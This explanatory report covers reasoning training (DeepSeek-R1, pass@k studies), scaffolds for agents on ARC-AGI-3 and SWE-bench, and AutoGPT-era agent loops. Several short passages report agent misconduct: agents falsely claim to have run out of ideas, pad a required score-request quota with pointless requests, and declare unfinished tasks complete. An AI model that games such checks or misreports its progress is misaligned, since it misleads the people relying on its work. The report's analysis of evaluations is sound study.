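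R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in several stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language. It then fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples. Around 600,000 of these were reasoning chains that the earlier model generated and DeepSeek filtered for correct answers, much as in STaR. A last round of reinforcement learning added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

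The table compares R1 with o1 and with DeepSeek-V3, a conventionally post-trained model from the same base:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
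| SimpleQA (recall of obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The o1 scores are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had difficulty using o1 from China. R1's largest gains over V3 are on problems with checkable answers. The gain on SWE-bench is smaller. DeepSeek says this is because it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where tests take a long time to run.

DeepSeek puts the cost of this training at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 per hour. Training R1-Zero cost $202,000, using 512 chips for 198 hours. R1's own reinforcement learning cost $82,000, and the fine-tuning data cost $10,000. The total leaves out staff, trial runs on a smaller model, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the base model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times as many as GPT-3. The $294,000 therefore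 covers only eliciting reasoning from an existing model, and a developer without such a model would have paid far more.

### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

DeepSeek leans towards elicitation as the explanation. It concludes that pre-trained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" and notes that V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code with written reasoning. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. On this account, the base model could already generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning selected the good ones.

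Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the idea using pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* samples is correct. They compared base Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics.

The trained versions solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem, in one comparison by nearly 30 points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models solved more on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

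An invented example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. The base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 60% and lowers B to 0%, so the average for a single attempt rises from 3% to 30%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves A and solves B 92% of the time, while the trained model never solves B. Training made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues observed this tradeoff as training went on, with the single-attempt score rising and the 256-attempt score falling.

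Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved. On AIME, it had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. These checks are reassuring but small, and the AIME curves deserve less trust than the programming curves, because a guessed program will hardly ever pass all the tests.

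*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without any reinforcement learning. Karan and Du draw answers from a base model's power distribution, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to *p*(answer)^α, with α greater than 1. If one answer is twice as probable as another, α = 4 makes it sixteen times as probable. Computing this exactly would require summing over every possible answer, so they approximate it with a random search that repeatedly revises a draft and tends to keep revisions to which the model assigns higher probability. With one final answer per question, the base model did as well as one trained by a leading reinforcement-learning method, and sometimes better.

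The power distribution is closely related to the RLHF objective described earlier. The objective's exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β). If the reward is the model's own log-probability for the answer, the result is the starting probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β, which is a power distribution. Sampling from the power distribution can therefore have effects similar to those of reinforcement learning, without using any information from outside the model.

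The result is somewhat surprising because Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that picking the most probable of many sampled chains helped far less than voting. The two studies used different search methods and different models, and the base models of 2025 had probably been trained on much more written-out reasoning. Later work, including *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), has developed power sampling further. Developers have also adopted Yue and colleagues' way of testing. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) scores base models by many independent attempts, and finds that open base models from Qwen and NVIDIA occasionally solve difficult problems without any examples in the prompt.

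The most practical of several replies is that a correct answer somewhere among 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't identify it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and use pass@*k* only to measure whether a model can reach a correct answer. A programmer with good tests can find the right attempt, but a doctor given 256 diagnoses can't. For users like the doctor, training that raises the success rate from 1% to 60% is a large gain in capability.

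A second reply is that the result might not hold at larger scale. Yue and colleagues studied models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained with published methods, and they call for longer training, better exploration and multi-step tasks, which they think might produce new abilities. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a model twenty times larger but does not compare it with its base model over many attempts, so the question remains open at that size. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did widen the range of problems the model could solve.

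The order in which the model meets the problems may matter too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier to harder problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. This is plausible because GRPO gets some signal from problems at the edge of the model's ability but none from problems far beyond it. Each round of training could bring the next problems within reach.

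Something like this happened in STaR's addition experiments. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time and almost never got longer ones right. After 16 rounds of training on its own chains of reasoning, including those it wrote with the answer as a hint, it averaged 89.5% accuracy on numbers of one to five digits. This gain is hard to describe as making an ability that prompting could already elicit more reliable. But the worked examples had already spelled out how to carry digits, so the model learned to follow a method rather than invent one.

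The first section's test counts training as elicitation if the model could already reach the ability in a reasonable number of attempts. By that test, the short reinforcement-learning runs of 2025 were mostly elicitation. That conclusion is weaker for the much longer runs since then, because a series of small extensions can add up to an ability that the base model would not have shown in any reasonable number of attempts.

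### Longer chains and a larger bill

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that most of the gain from this training comes from the longer chains of thought it makes useful. In his reading of OpenAI's published scores for o1, reinforcement learning gave a notable improvement at a fixed chain length, but letting the trained model write about 30 times as much gave a larger one.

R1-Zero provides some independent support. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of its answers, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, after about 8,200 updates, and reports that both length and accuracy jumped at that point. But the effect of longer answers is hard to separate from the effect of training, since a base model doesn't automatically use extra tokens well and may need training to do so.

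Ord also compared how steeply scores rise with each kind of compute. On AIME, 100 times more inference compute took o1 from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning took it from about 33% to 66%. At the slope for reinforcement learning, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times more compute. He read these slopes off charts after OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. He then checked them against a later chart for o3, o1's successor, where 10,000 times more training took the score from about 26% to 88%. There is little evidence outside AIME, and because scores can't exceed 100%, they are a poor guide to how performance on harder problems would respond.

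Even with such poor returns, scaling up this training was worthwhile when it used only a tiny share of total compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI thinks this explains why GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model, where extra compute brought larger gains.

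Compute for reasoning training grew quickly relative to pre-training compute. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute for reasoning could grow tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. The public evidence is roughly consistent with that. Ord puts o1's reinforcement learning at about 1% of its pre-training compute. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had nearly reached that point by October 2025. In September 2025 Epoch AI did not expect growth at this pace to last much more than a year.

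At the frontier, reinforcement learning on reasoning took little compute relative to pre-training for about ten months at xAI, from o1 to Grok 4, and perhaps for a year or more at its rivals. These figures cover only the final training runs, not the experiments behind them, which Epoch AI thinks are a large and growing part of OpenAI's spending. The technique had also needed little compute for a much longer period before o1, when hardly anyone used it. STaR showed the effect with a 6-billion-parameter model in March 2022, although DeepSeek's remarks about V3-Base suggest that the base models of that time would have gained less.

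Training on reasoning remains cheap for anyone who starts from a model that someone else has trained and published. Dang and Ngo's $42 run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model is an extreme case, but a university department or a small company could afford even R1's $294,000.

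## Giving the model tools and surrounding software

Reinforcement learning gets a model to write longer and better chains of thought, but the model still writes every word of them. If a task depends on what a file contains or what a program does when it runs, a model that can only write has to guess. A scaffold lets it read the file or run the program. Adding one leaves the weights unchanged but takes engineering time and extra inference compute.

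### One turn of the loop

Suppose a shop's website charges some customers too little, and the owner asks a language-model agent to fix it. One turn of the agent's loop goes like this:

1. The scaffold builds a prompt from general instructions, a description of each tool, the owner's request and the record of earlier turns.
2. The model writes some reasoning, for example that the code may be applying a 10% discount twice.
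3. The model writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format. Here it asks to run the test for discounts.
4. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the test and captures the output: expected 90, got 81.
5. The scaffold adds the call and the output to the record, and the next turn starts from the longer text.

The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, or when it reaches a limit on turns or spending. The model only produces text, and the scaffold does everything that affects the outside world.

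Only the record carries over from one turn to the next, and the model has to reread all of it every turn, which gets expensive. If each of 50 turns adds 2,000 tokens, the record ends at 100,000 tokens, but the model has read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens in total. Providers can reduce the cost by storing the network's internal results for text it has already read.

### ReAct and Toolformer

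In late 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT project trained a GPT-3 model to browse the web. A year later, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) produced similar behavior in PaLM with only a few-shot prompt. The worked examples in the prompt alternated between a written thought, an action such as a Wikipedia search, and its result.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one article, ReAct scored 27.4%, below the 29.4% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. In a sample of failures that Yao and colleagues read, invented facts accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. However, ReAct's reasoning went wrong more often, and unhelpful search results caused 23% of its failures. Combining the two methods gave the best score, 35.1%. Whenever ReAct's search loop ended without an answer, the model generated several chains of thought and took the most common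 answer.

ReAct helped much more on tasks that consist of a series of actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, its best prompt completed 71% of tasks. The best prompt without written thoughts completed 45%, and an agent trained on demonstrations of the game completed 37%.

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) at Meta trained tool use into the weights in *Toolformer*. They started from GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model that Zelikman and colleagues had used for STaR. GPT-J inserted possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools into ordinary web text, and a program ran the calls. The researchers kept a call only if

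*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ.

Here *L*⁺ is the model's prediction error on the words that follow, given the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the lower of its errors with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. A calculator call that returns 0.29 just before the text reads "29%" passes this test easily. Fine-tuning on the calls that passed taught the model when to use a tool, with no human labels beyond a few examples.

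Toolformer raised the score on ASDiv, a set of simple word problems, from 7.5% to 40.4%. GPT-3, nearly thirty times larger but without tools, scored 14.0%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Toolformer scored only 48.8%, compared with 65.9% for GPT-3, so a simple search engine did not make up for the larger model's greater knowledge. Toolformer also could not use one tool's result as input to another, which models running in a loop routinely do. In 2023, AutoGPT and similar programs ran GPT-4 in such loops.

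### The parts of a scaffold

Much of the recent evidence on scaffolds comes from a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. An agent's score on a level is the square of the ratio of human moves to agent moves, up to a cap. If the human baseline is 10 moves and the agent takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 1%. People can finish every game, while the best model at the release scored 0.5%.

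The foundation tested the models almost bare. Other groups soon added the usual parts.

The most useful tool for these games is a shell that runs Python. A model can write a program that imitates the game, then have it search thousands of move sequences, which would be infeasible in words. The company Symbolica had tried something similar on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. It reports in *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) that 350 lines of Python that let the model write and run code raised GPT-5.2's score by 10 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 20.

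**Memory.** *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues at Duke University, 2026) stores an agent's history in a plain text file. After every move, the scaffold adds an entry with the move, the agent's plan, the score and the resulting board. The agent searches the file with code, for instance to list every move at which the score changed.

A board has 4,096 cells, so at one token per cell, 500 moves produce about two million tokens, more than current models can read at once. A scaffold can drop the oldest part of the record, or use compaction, in which the model summarises the record and continues from the summary. But a summary may leave out a detail that matters a hundred moves later, so Fox and colleagues store the full record and make the agent look things up in it.

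**Sub-agents** are separate runs of a model, each with its own record, that work on part of the task and report back. Symbolica's scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 uses a main agent to direct an explorer, a theorist, a tester and a solver. In Karten's *Continual Harness*, the main agent can create and edit its own sub-agents, memory and reusable skills while it plays.

**Checks.** A scaffold called Schema requires the agent to write a function that predicts the next board, then compares its predictions with the results of moves already made. Tests do the same job in programming. Such checks take almost no compute and are hard to pass with a wrong answer.

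Fox and colleagues tested which parts matter. Their baseline was an ordinary coding agent, which already had a shell and could keep its own notes. Adding the log raised its score on the 25 public games by an average of 18.0 percentage points, and by at least 15.7 points for each of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. Further additions, such as special tools for writing notes, made little difference. The most elaborate alternative for GPT-5.5 had two sub-agents and a prompt of about 600 lines. It scored 45.1%, against 41.2% for the log with a prompt of about 30 lines, but used 5.8 times as many tokens.

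The comparison has some weaknesses. Fox and colleagues built one of the competitors, scores varied a lot from run to run, and they rescored the rival scaffolds' published runs under a 500-move limit that those scaffolds' designers had not chosen. Their conclusion still agrees with the doubts of a rival scaffold's designer, Rodionov, who concedes in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) that his earlier agent combined three ideas and left unclear which one accounted for its performance.

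### Two settings and a threefold gain

GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics by the summer of 2026, but scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute the low score to two problems in the foundation's scaffold.

The scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and the short notes it had attached to them, but not the plans or deductions behind them, so it worked out the game again each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most about 42 boards at one character per cell.

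Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. Neither change was specific to puzzle games. OpenAI trains its models with the reasoning kept in the record, and runs ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, the same way.

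OpenAI has an interest in a higher score and measured this one itself, on public games. But François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered general settings fair if every customer could use them, nobody had developed them for the test, and the report stated the settings and the cost.

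The foundation then ran the next model both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports the results on the semi-private games, which the public can't see. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to compact long records and to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests, in a form the tester can't read.

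| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The widely quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort the gain is 35.9 points, and the run costs a third less. Costs fall as effort rises because a model that thinks harder finishes in fewer moves, and each move requires another paid request.

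Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. This is hard to explain if the gain came mainly from preserving hidden reasoning, because there should have been little to preserve. In that run, most of the gain probably came from compaction or from text that Astra wrote openly.

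Constantin also warns against the comparison that spread furthest after the launch, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's score comes from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The difference between the two models there is larger than the difference between Astra's scores on its two harnesses, so Constantin's headline gives the scaffold too much credit.

### The perfect scores on public games

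NVIDIA researchers reported 100% with Claude Opus 5, a claim that holds up if read narrowly. Their agent, AVO, finished all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 6,624 moves, about 12% fewer than another scaffold needed with the same model. They had built AVO to speed up programs for graphics chips. It keeps a persistent memory of earlier attempts and results, and a supervisor program steps in when the main agent gets stuck or repeats itself.

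The official score for Opus 5 was 30.16%, about 70 points below the result with AVO, but this gap doesn't measure AVO's contribution. NVIDIA says so in its own post, and adds that its result covers neither private set, whereas official scores come from the private games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also gives the official score for only one effort level, because the foundation had little time for testing.

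It is unclear whether the public games are easier. The foundation's paper describes them as easier than the private games, but ARC Prize's testing policy now calls them harder than the semi-private ones. With the same scaffold, Sol scored higher on the public games, 13.3% against 7.8%, which is consistent with the paper's description. Either way, all scaffold designers have had access to the public games since March.

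A second result makes it less likely that AVO's particular design was essential. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes running Opus 5 with little more than the log file from Duke, a shell and file-handling tools. The agent wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. This is a vendor's claim about its own open-source toolkit, though the code is public. Opus 4.6 had scored 42.4% with nearly the same log under the 500-move limit, so much of the near-perfect score is probably due to the newer model.

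### Handicaps, abilities and solutions

These gains differ in kind, and the difference decides what a score says about the model.

Sol already kept its reasoning in OpenAI's products, but the test had discarded it. The higher score, with the reasoning kept, is therefore the better estimate of what users get. The evidence for Astra is especially clean because the adapter contains no advice about games and the test used games that outsiders had not seen.

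A log file or a Python shell gives a model abilities it lacks on its own. No model can store two million tokens of game boards exactly in its context, or run a long search without outside software. The resulting skill is that of the model and software combined, not of the model alone. This distinction matters less for a safety test, because anyone who can use the model can also attach a shell.

In the most extreme case, the designer writes the solution into the scaffold. The foundation deliberately built an example, a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves, without any contribution from the model.

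Many scaffolds fall between giving a model a new ability and giving it the solution. For example, a 600-line prompt that tells the agent to build a simulator of the game contains no answers, but it includes its designers' understanding of what these games have in common. Testing the scaffold on problems its designers never saw shows how much that understanding matters.

The foundation attempted this before the release by hiring researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then testing the scaffolds on the full public set. Duke's scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with and without the scaffold. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described TR87 as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one, and others have repeated this.

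The foundation's paper doesn't support that description. The researchers had worked on three other games, so both of these were new to the scaffold's designers. The two results show that a scaffold that transfers very well to one new game may be useless on the next, but they can't show that it worked only where its designers had seen the answers. The 97.1% score also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the board and handle the format, as the foundation acknowledges. The foundation concludes more broadly that scores from engineered scaffolds don't carry over to unseen games, but that conclusion needs results for all the games, and the paper reports only these two. Fox and colleagues later reported an average of 42.4% for the same model over the whole public set, which suggests that a general scaffold can carry over to a fair number of games.

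Chollet's case for testing without scaffolds doesn't depend on this experiment. He wants to measure general intelligence, and ordinary people solve the games with no preparation, so a generally intelligent system should not need someone to prepare it either. That is reasonable for his purpose, but a company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs the score with the best scaffold an outsider could build.

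### Plain and elaborate scaffolds in programming

In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo special commands for viewing, searching and editing files. With these commands, the model fixed 18% of 300 real software bugs, compared with 11% when it used an ordinary Linux shell. The commands mostly prevented clumsy mistakes. For example, the scaffold rejected edits that would have broken a program's syntax.

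Even then, simpler scaffolding could work better. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) replaced the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence in which GPT-4o located the fault, wrote several repairs and chose one. It fixed 32% of the same 300 bugs, more than any open-source agent had at the time, at about $0.70 each.

Better models then made much of this engineering unnecessary. In July 2025 the SWE-agent group released a version with about 100 lines of Python and the shell as its only tool. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed about 65% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fixed slightly fewer with the best public scaffold and about half as many with a plain one, so upgrading the model raised the score roughly as much as all the scaffold engineering had. This is consistent with METR's 2024 study, in which a more elaborate scaffold gave GPT-4 no significant gain.

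The plain scaffold is arguably the fairer test of a model, but it gives a poor estimate of the most the model can do, because a company that wants bugs fixed will pay for the extra software if it adds ten points to the score.

### Agents that stop too early

Some capability goes unused because the agent gives up. In experiments from June 2026, agents had to write instructions for generating poems that please a hidden judge, and could request a limited number of the judge's scores to learn what scores well. The more scores Claude Opus 4.6 could request, the smaller the share it used. Telling the agent that the task was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible improved its results without making it request more scores. For GPT-5.5, that addition alone raised the normalised result from 0.133 to 0.412.

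Forcing the agent to continue worked badly. When the scaffold answered every submission with a request to work harder, 13 of 15 runs ended with the agent insisting that it had run out of ideas, with more than half the allowance left on average. When the scaffold refused to finish until the agent had used 95% of its allowance, the agent requested large batches of scores for old attempts just to reach that level. It worked better to end the run at each submission and start a fresh copy of the agent with the files and a summary from the last one. Restarting this way and the encouraging prompt together roughly doubled the results.

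These tasks were all of one type. The encouragement also gave the agent information, because the experimenters knew that a near-perfect solution existed, and someone with a new problem usually doesn't know that. Still, a tester who looked only at the default runs would not have guessed that the same agent could do twice as well.

### Why testers missed the gains

OpenAI had already built both settings into its products, so a missing idea is a poor explanation for why the tests didn't use them. The people who tested the model lacked a connection to the people who knew how it normally ran. The foundation had good reasons for its choice, because one simple scaffold for every model makes comparisons fair and is easier to maintain.

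A low score was also easy to believe because the foundation had designed ARC-AGI-3 to expose a weakness in current models. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote down a strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it to classify the failures. Because that procedure is meant to find mistakes in the model's reasoning, it will tend to attribute failures to the model even when the scaffold has erased what the model knew. Bigio and Sanders also thought the model was at fault when they first read Sol's logs, and they credit the foundation's analysis with making them look more closely. They say a generic scaffold that dropped reasoning had already misled them about another public benchmark.

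OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate, but a company doesn't have that reason when a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills.

The log file is a better candidate for a missing idea, since keeping a record and searching it is not new. Opus 4.6 was available when the games came out in March 2026, and its official score was 0.5%. In July, Fox and colleagues reported a score of 42.4% for it on the public games. The overhang lasted four months, on the generous assumption that nobody had done as well in between. Fox and colleagues argue that their method depends on models that are good at writing code, and their results partly support this. The log added a similar number of points to every model they tried, but the total score depended heavily on the model. With a limit of 2,000 moves, Fable 5 reached 94.6% for about $1,500.

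### From the scaffold into the weights

The foundation expects the best general ideas to move from outsiders' scaffolds into the developers' own software and finally into the models. Its example is chain of thought, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and became a trained behaviour of o1. Tool use made a similar move, from ReAct's prompt to models that developers train to call tools. *PRO-LONG* names training a model together with its log as the next candidate for this move.

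Astra may be an example of this. The foundation reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. Schema and the 600-line prompt had instructed earlier models to do much the same in code. This resemblance is weak evidence, because a model that reasons better in general might take such notes without any training on games.

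Developers can also train models on material close to a benchmark's answers. The foundation believes that leading models have seen a great deal of material resembling its two earlier benchmarks, whether by accident or on purpose. While solving one such puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. A score gained this way can be mistaken for general ability until the model is tested on different puzzles.

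Models still depend on scaffolds after a scaffold's behaviour has been trained into them. OpenAI's models learned to rely on reasoning that stays in the record, which is partly why they did so badly in a test that discarded it. Astra still lost 36 points at maximum effort when its reasoning was discarded. The more closely developers fit a model to their own software, the more tests with a neutral scaffold will understate what the model can do.

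## AutoGPT and the agent programs of 2023

The scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 worked because the models of 2026 could write code, read its output and keep going for hundreds of moves. Three years earlier, many people had put GPT-4 into a similar loop, and it rarely finished long tasks. The code for these loops was free to download, so a missing idea can't fully explain the failures.

### Two programs in three days

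OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On 28 March the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima shared a "task-driven autonomous agent" on Twitter, which he then cut down to a 140-line script called BabyAGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most tasks. Nakajima said the name came from reactions to his first version and that he did not mean to imply he had built AGI. On 30 March Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT.

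Others described these programs less carefully than Nakajima did. KDnuggets' *Baby AGI* (2023) was subtitled "The Birth of a Fully Autonomous AI". AutoGPT's launch post, which Soter reprinted in a newsletter, invited people to give the AI "whatever task you like". The project's introduction, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, called the program experimental but said it would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set".

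AutoGPT soon became the top trending project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. After about a year it had 161,310 stars (users' bookmarks) and 42,098 forks (copies made to change the code), according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software. The company behind AutoGPT raised $12 million in October 2023. One user gave the program the goal of destroying humanity, and it looked up nuclear weapons and posted contemptuous tweets.

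### What AutoGPT did at each step

Weng (2023) reproduced AutoGPT's prompt in *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents*, a survey of agent programs. The user supplied a name, a role and up to five goals. The prompt added a list of 20 commands the model could use, including searching Google, reading a web page, writing a file, running Python, starting another agent and declaring the task complete. It also included an instruction never to ask the user for help.

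Each reply had to be in JSON, a strict format that software can read. The reply contained the model's reasoning, a plan written as a short list, a criticism of its own work and one command. The scaffold ran the command and began the next turn. Weng noted that much of AutoGPT's code dealt with reading these replies, because the model often got the format wrong.

AutoGPT's prompt included a warning that the model's short-term memory held about 4,000 words and an instruction to save anything important to files. Older material went into a vector database, which stores each note with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Notes with similar meanings have similar lists, so at each step the scaffold could fetch the notes closest to the current situation. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, gave its own version of AutoGPT this kind of memory.

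BabyAGI was built around a task list. According to *babyagi*, the project's introduction, the script ran an endless loop in which it took the first task, had the model carry it out, stored the result in a vector database, and had the model write new tasks and put them in order. Without tools, it produced a sensible list of tasks but no concrete results, according to LangChain's *BabyAGI*.

ReAct had used the basic loop in 2022, before either program, so AutoGPT's contribution was mostly to package it for anyone with an OpenAI account.

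### How a run goes wrong

Suppose a user asks AutoGPT to compare waterproof headphones under $100 and save the comparison to a file. This run is invented, but its fault was the one users complained about most:

1. The agent searches, opens a review and saves notes on two products.
2. It opens more reviews. Each page and each round of written thoughts adds several hundred words to the record.
3. After eight or ten steps the record passes 4,000 words, and the scaffold drops the oldest part, including the entry about saving the notes.
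4. The model writes a new plan from what it can still see. The goal is visible and the finished work isn't, so the plan begins with a search for headphones.
5. The database returns notes about headphones, since those are closest in meaning. They contain facts about products but no record of which steps the agent has finished.
6. The self-criticism comes from the same model with the same gap in its record. It recommends being more thorough, and the agent searches again.

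Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also blamed the limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The loop was expensive too. At GPT-4's prices of $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, a step with 4,000 words of input and 300 tokens of output cost about 18 cents, so fifty steps cost about $9.

Agents could also fail in the opposite way, by stopping too early. The model had to give a reason with the command that ended a run, but nothing in the loop checked whether the reason was true. An agent that had compared only two of its five planned products could declare success, and the user would discover the omission only by opening the file.

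### Small errors over many steps

The earlier formula for chains of thought, *pⁿ*, applies even more harshly to agents, because their tasks have more steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake spoils the task, it completes half of its tasks at a length of

*n* = ln 2 / (−ln *p*) ≈ 0.69 / (error rate per step).

Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task that the agent can finish half the time.

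| Error rate per step | Length finished half the time | Success over 20 steps | Success over 50 steps | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 steps | 12% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 14 steps | 36% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 69 steps | 82% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 98% | 95% | 82% |

A model that makes errors on 5% of steps looks impressive in a short demonstration but fails at almost any task that would take a person an afternoon. This explains some of the gap between the launch videos and what users found.

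Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, so the formula is too pessimistic for a good one. Let *e* be the error rate and *d* the share of errors that the agent catches and can undo. The chance that it eventually gets a step right is

(1 − *e*) / (1 − *e* × *d*).

With *e* = 5% and *d* = 90%, this is about 99.5%, and success over fifty steps rises from 8% to 77%. Catching errors can help as much as making ten times fewer of them. But a second attempt helps only if it differs from the first, and an agent that has lost the record of its first attempt is likely to repeat it. A critic that rejects correct work also does harm, because the agent then redoes finished steps.

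### What the benchmarks measured

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested AutoGPT on 466 questions that are easy for people but take several steps, such as finding the enrolment figure for a particular clinical trial. One coauthor worked at AutoGPT. The people who wrote the questions needed up to about five steps to answer those at Level 1, and five to ten at Level 2.

| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245 questions) | Level 3 (75 questions) | Minutes per Level 1 question |
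|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with plugins a person chose | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

AutoGPT correctly answered about 21 of the easiest questions (Level 1) and one of the 245 at Level 2, and took slightly longer than a person. Mialon and colleagues called its results disappointing even at Level 1, although their table shows it scoring higher than plain GPT-4 at that level. They suspected that the way AutoGPT called OpenAI's service had hurt its results, and wanted to test it again.

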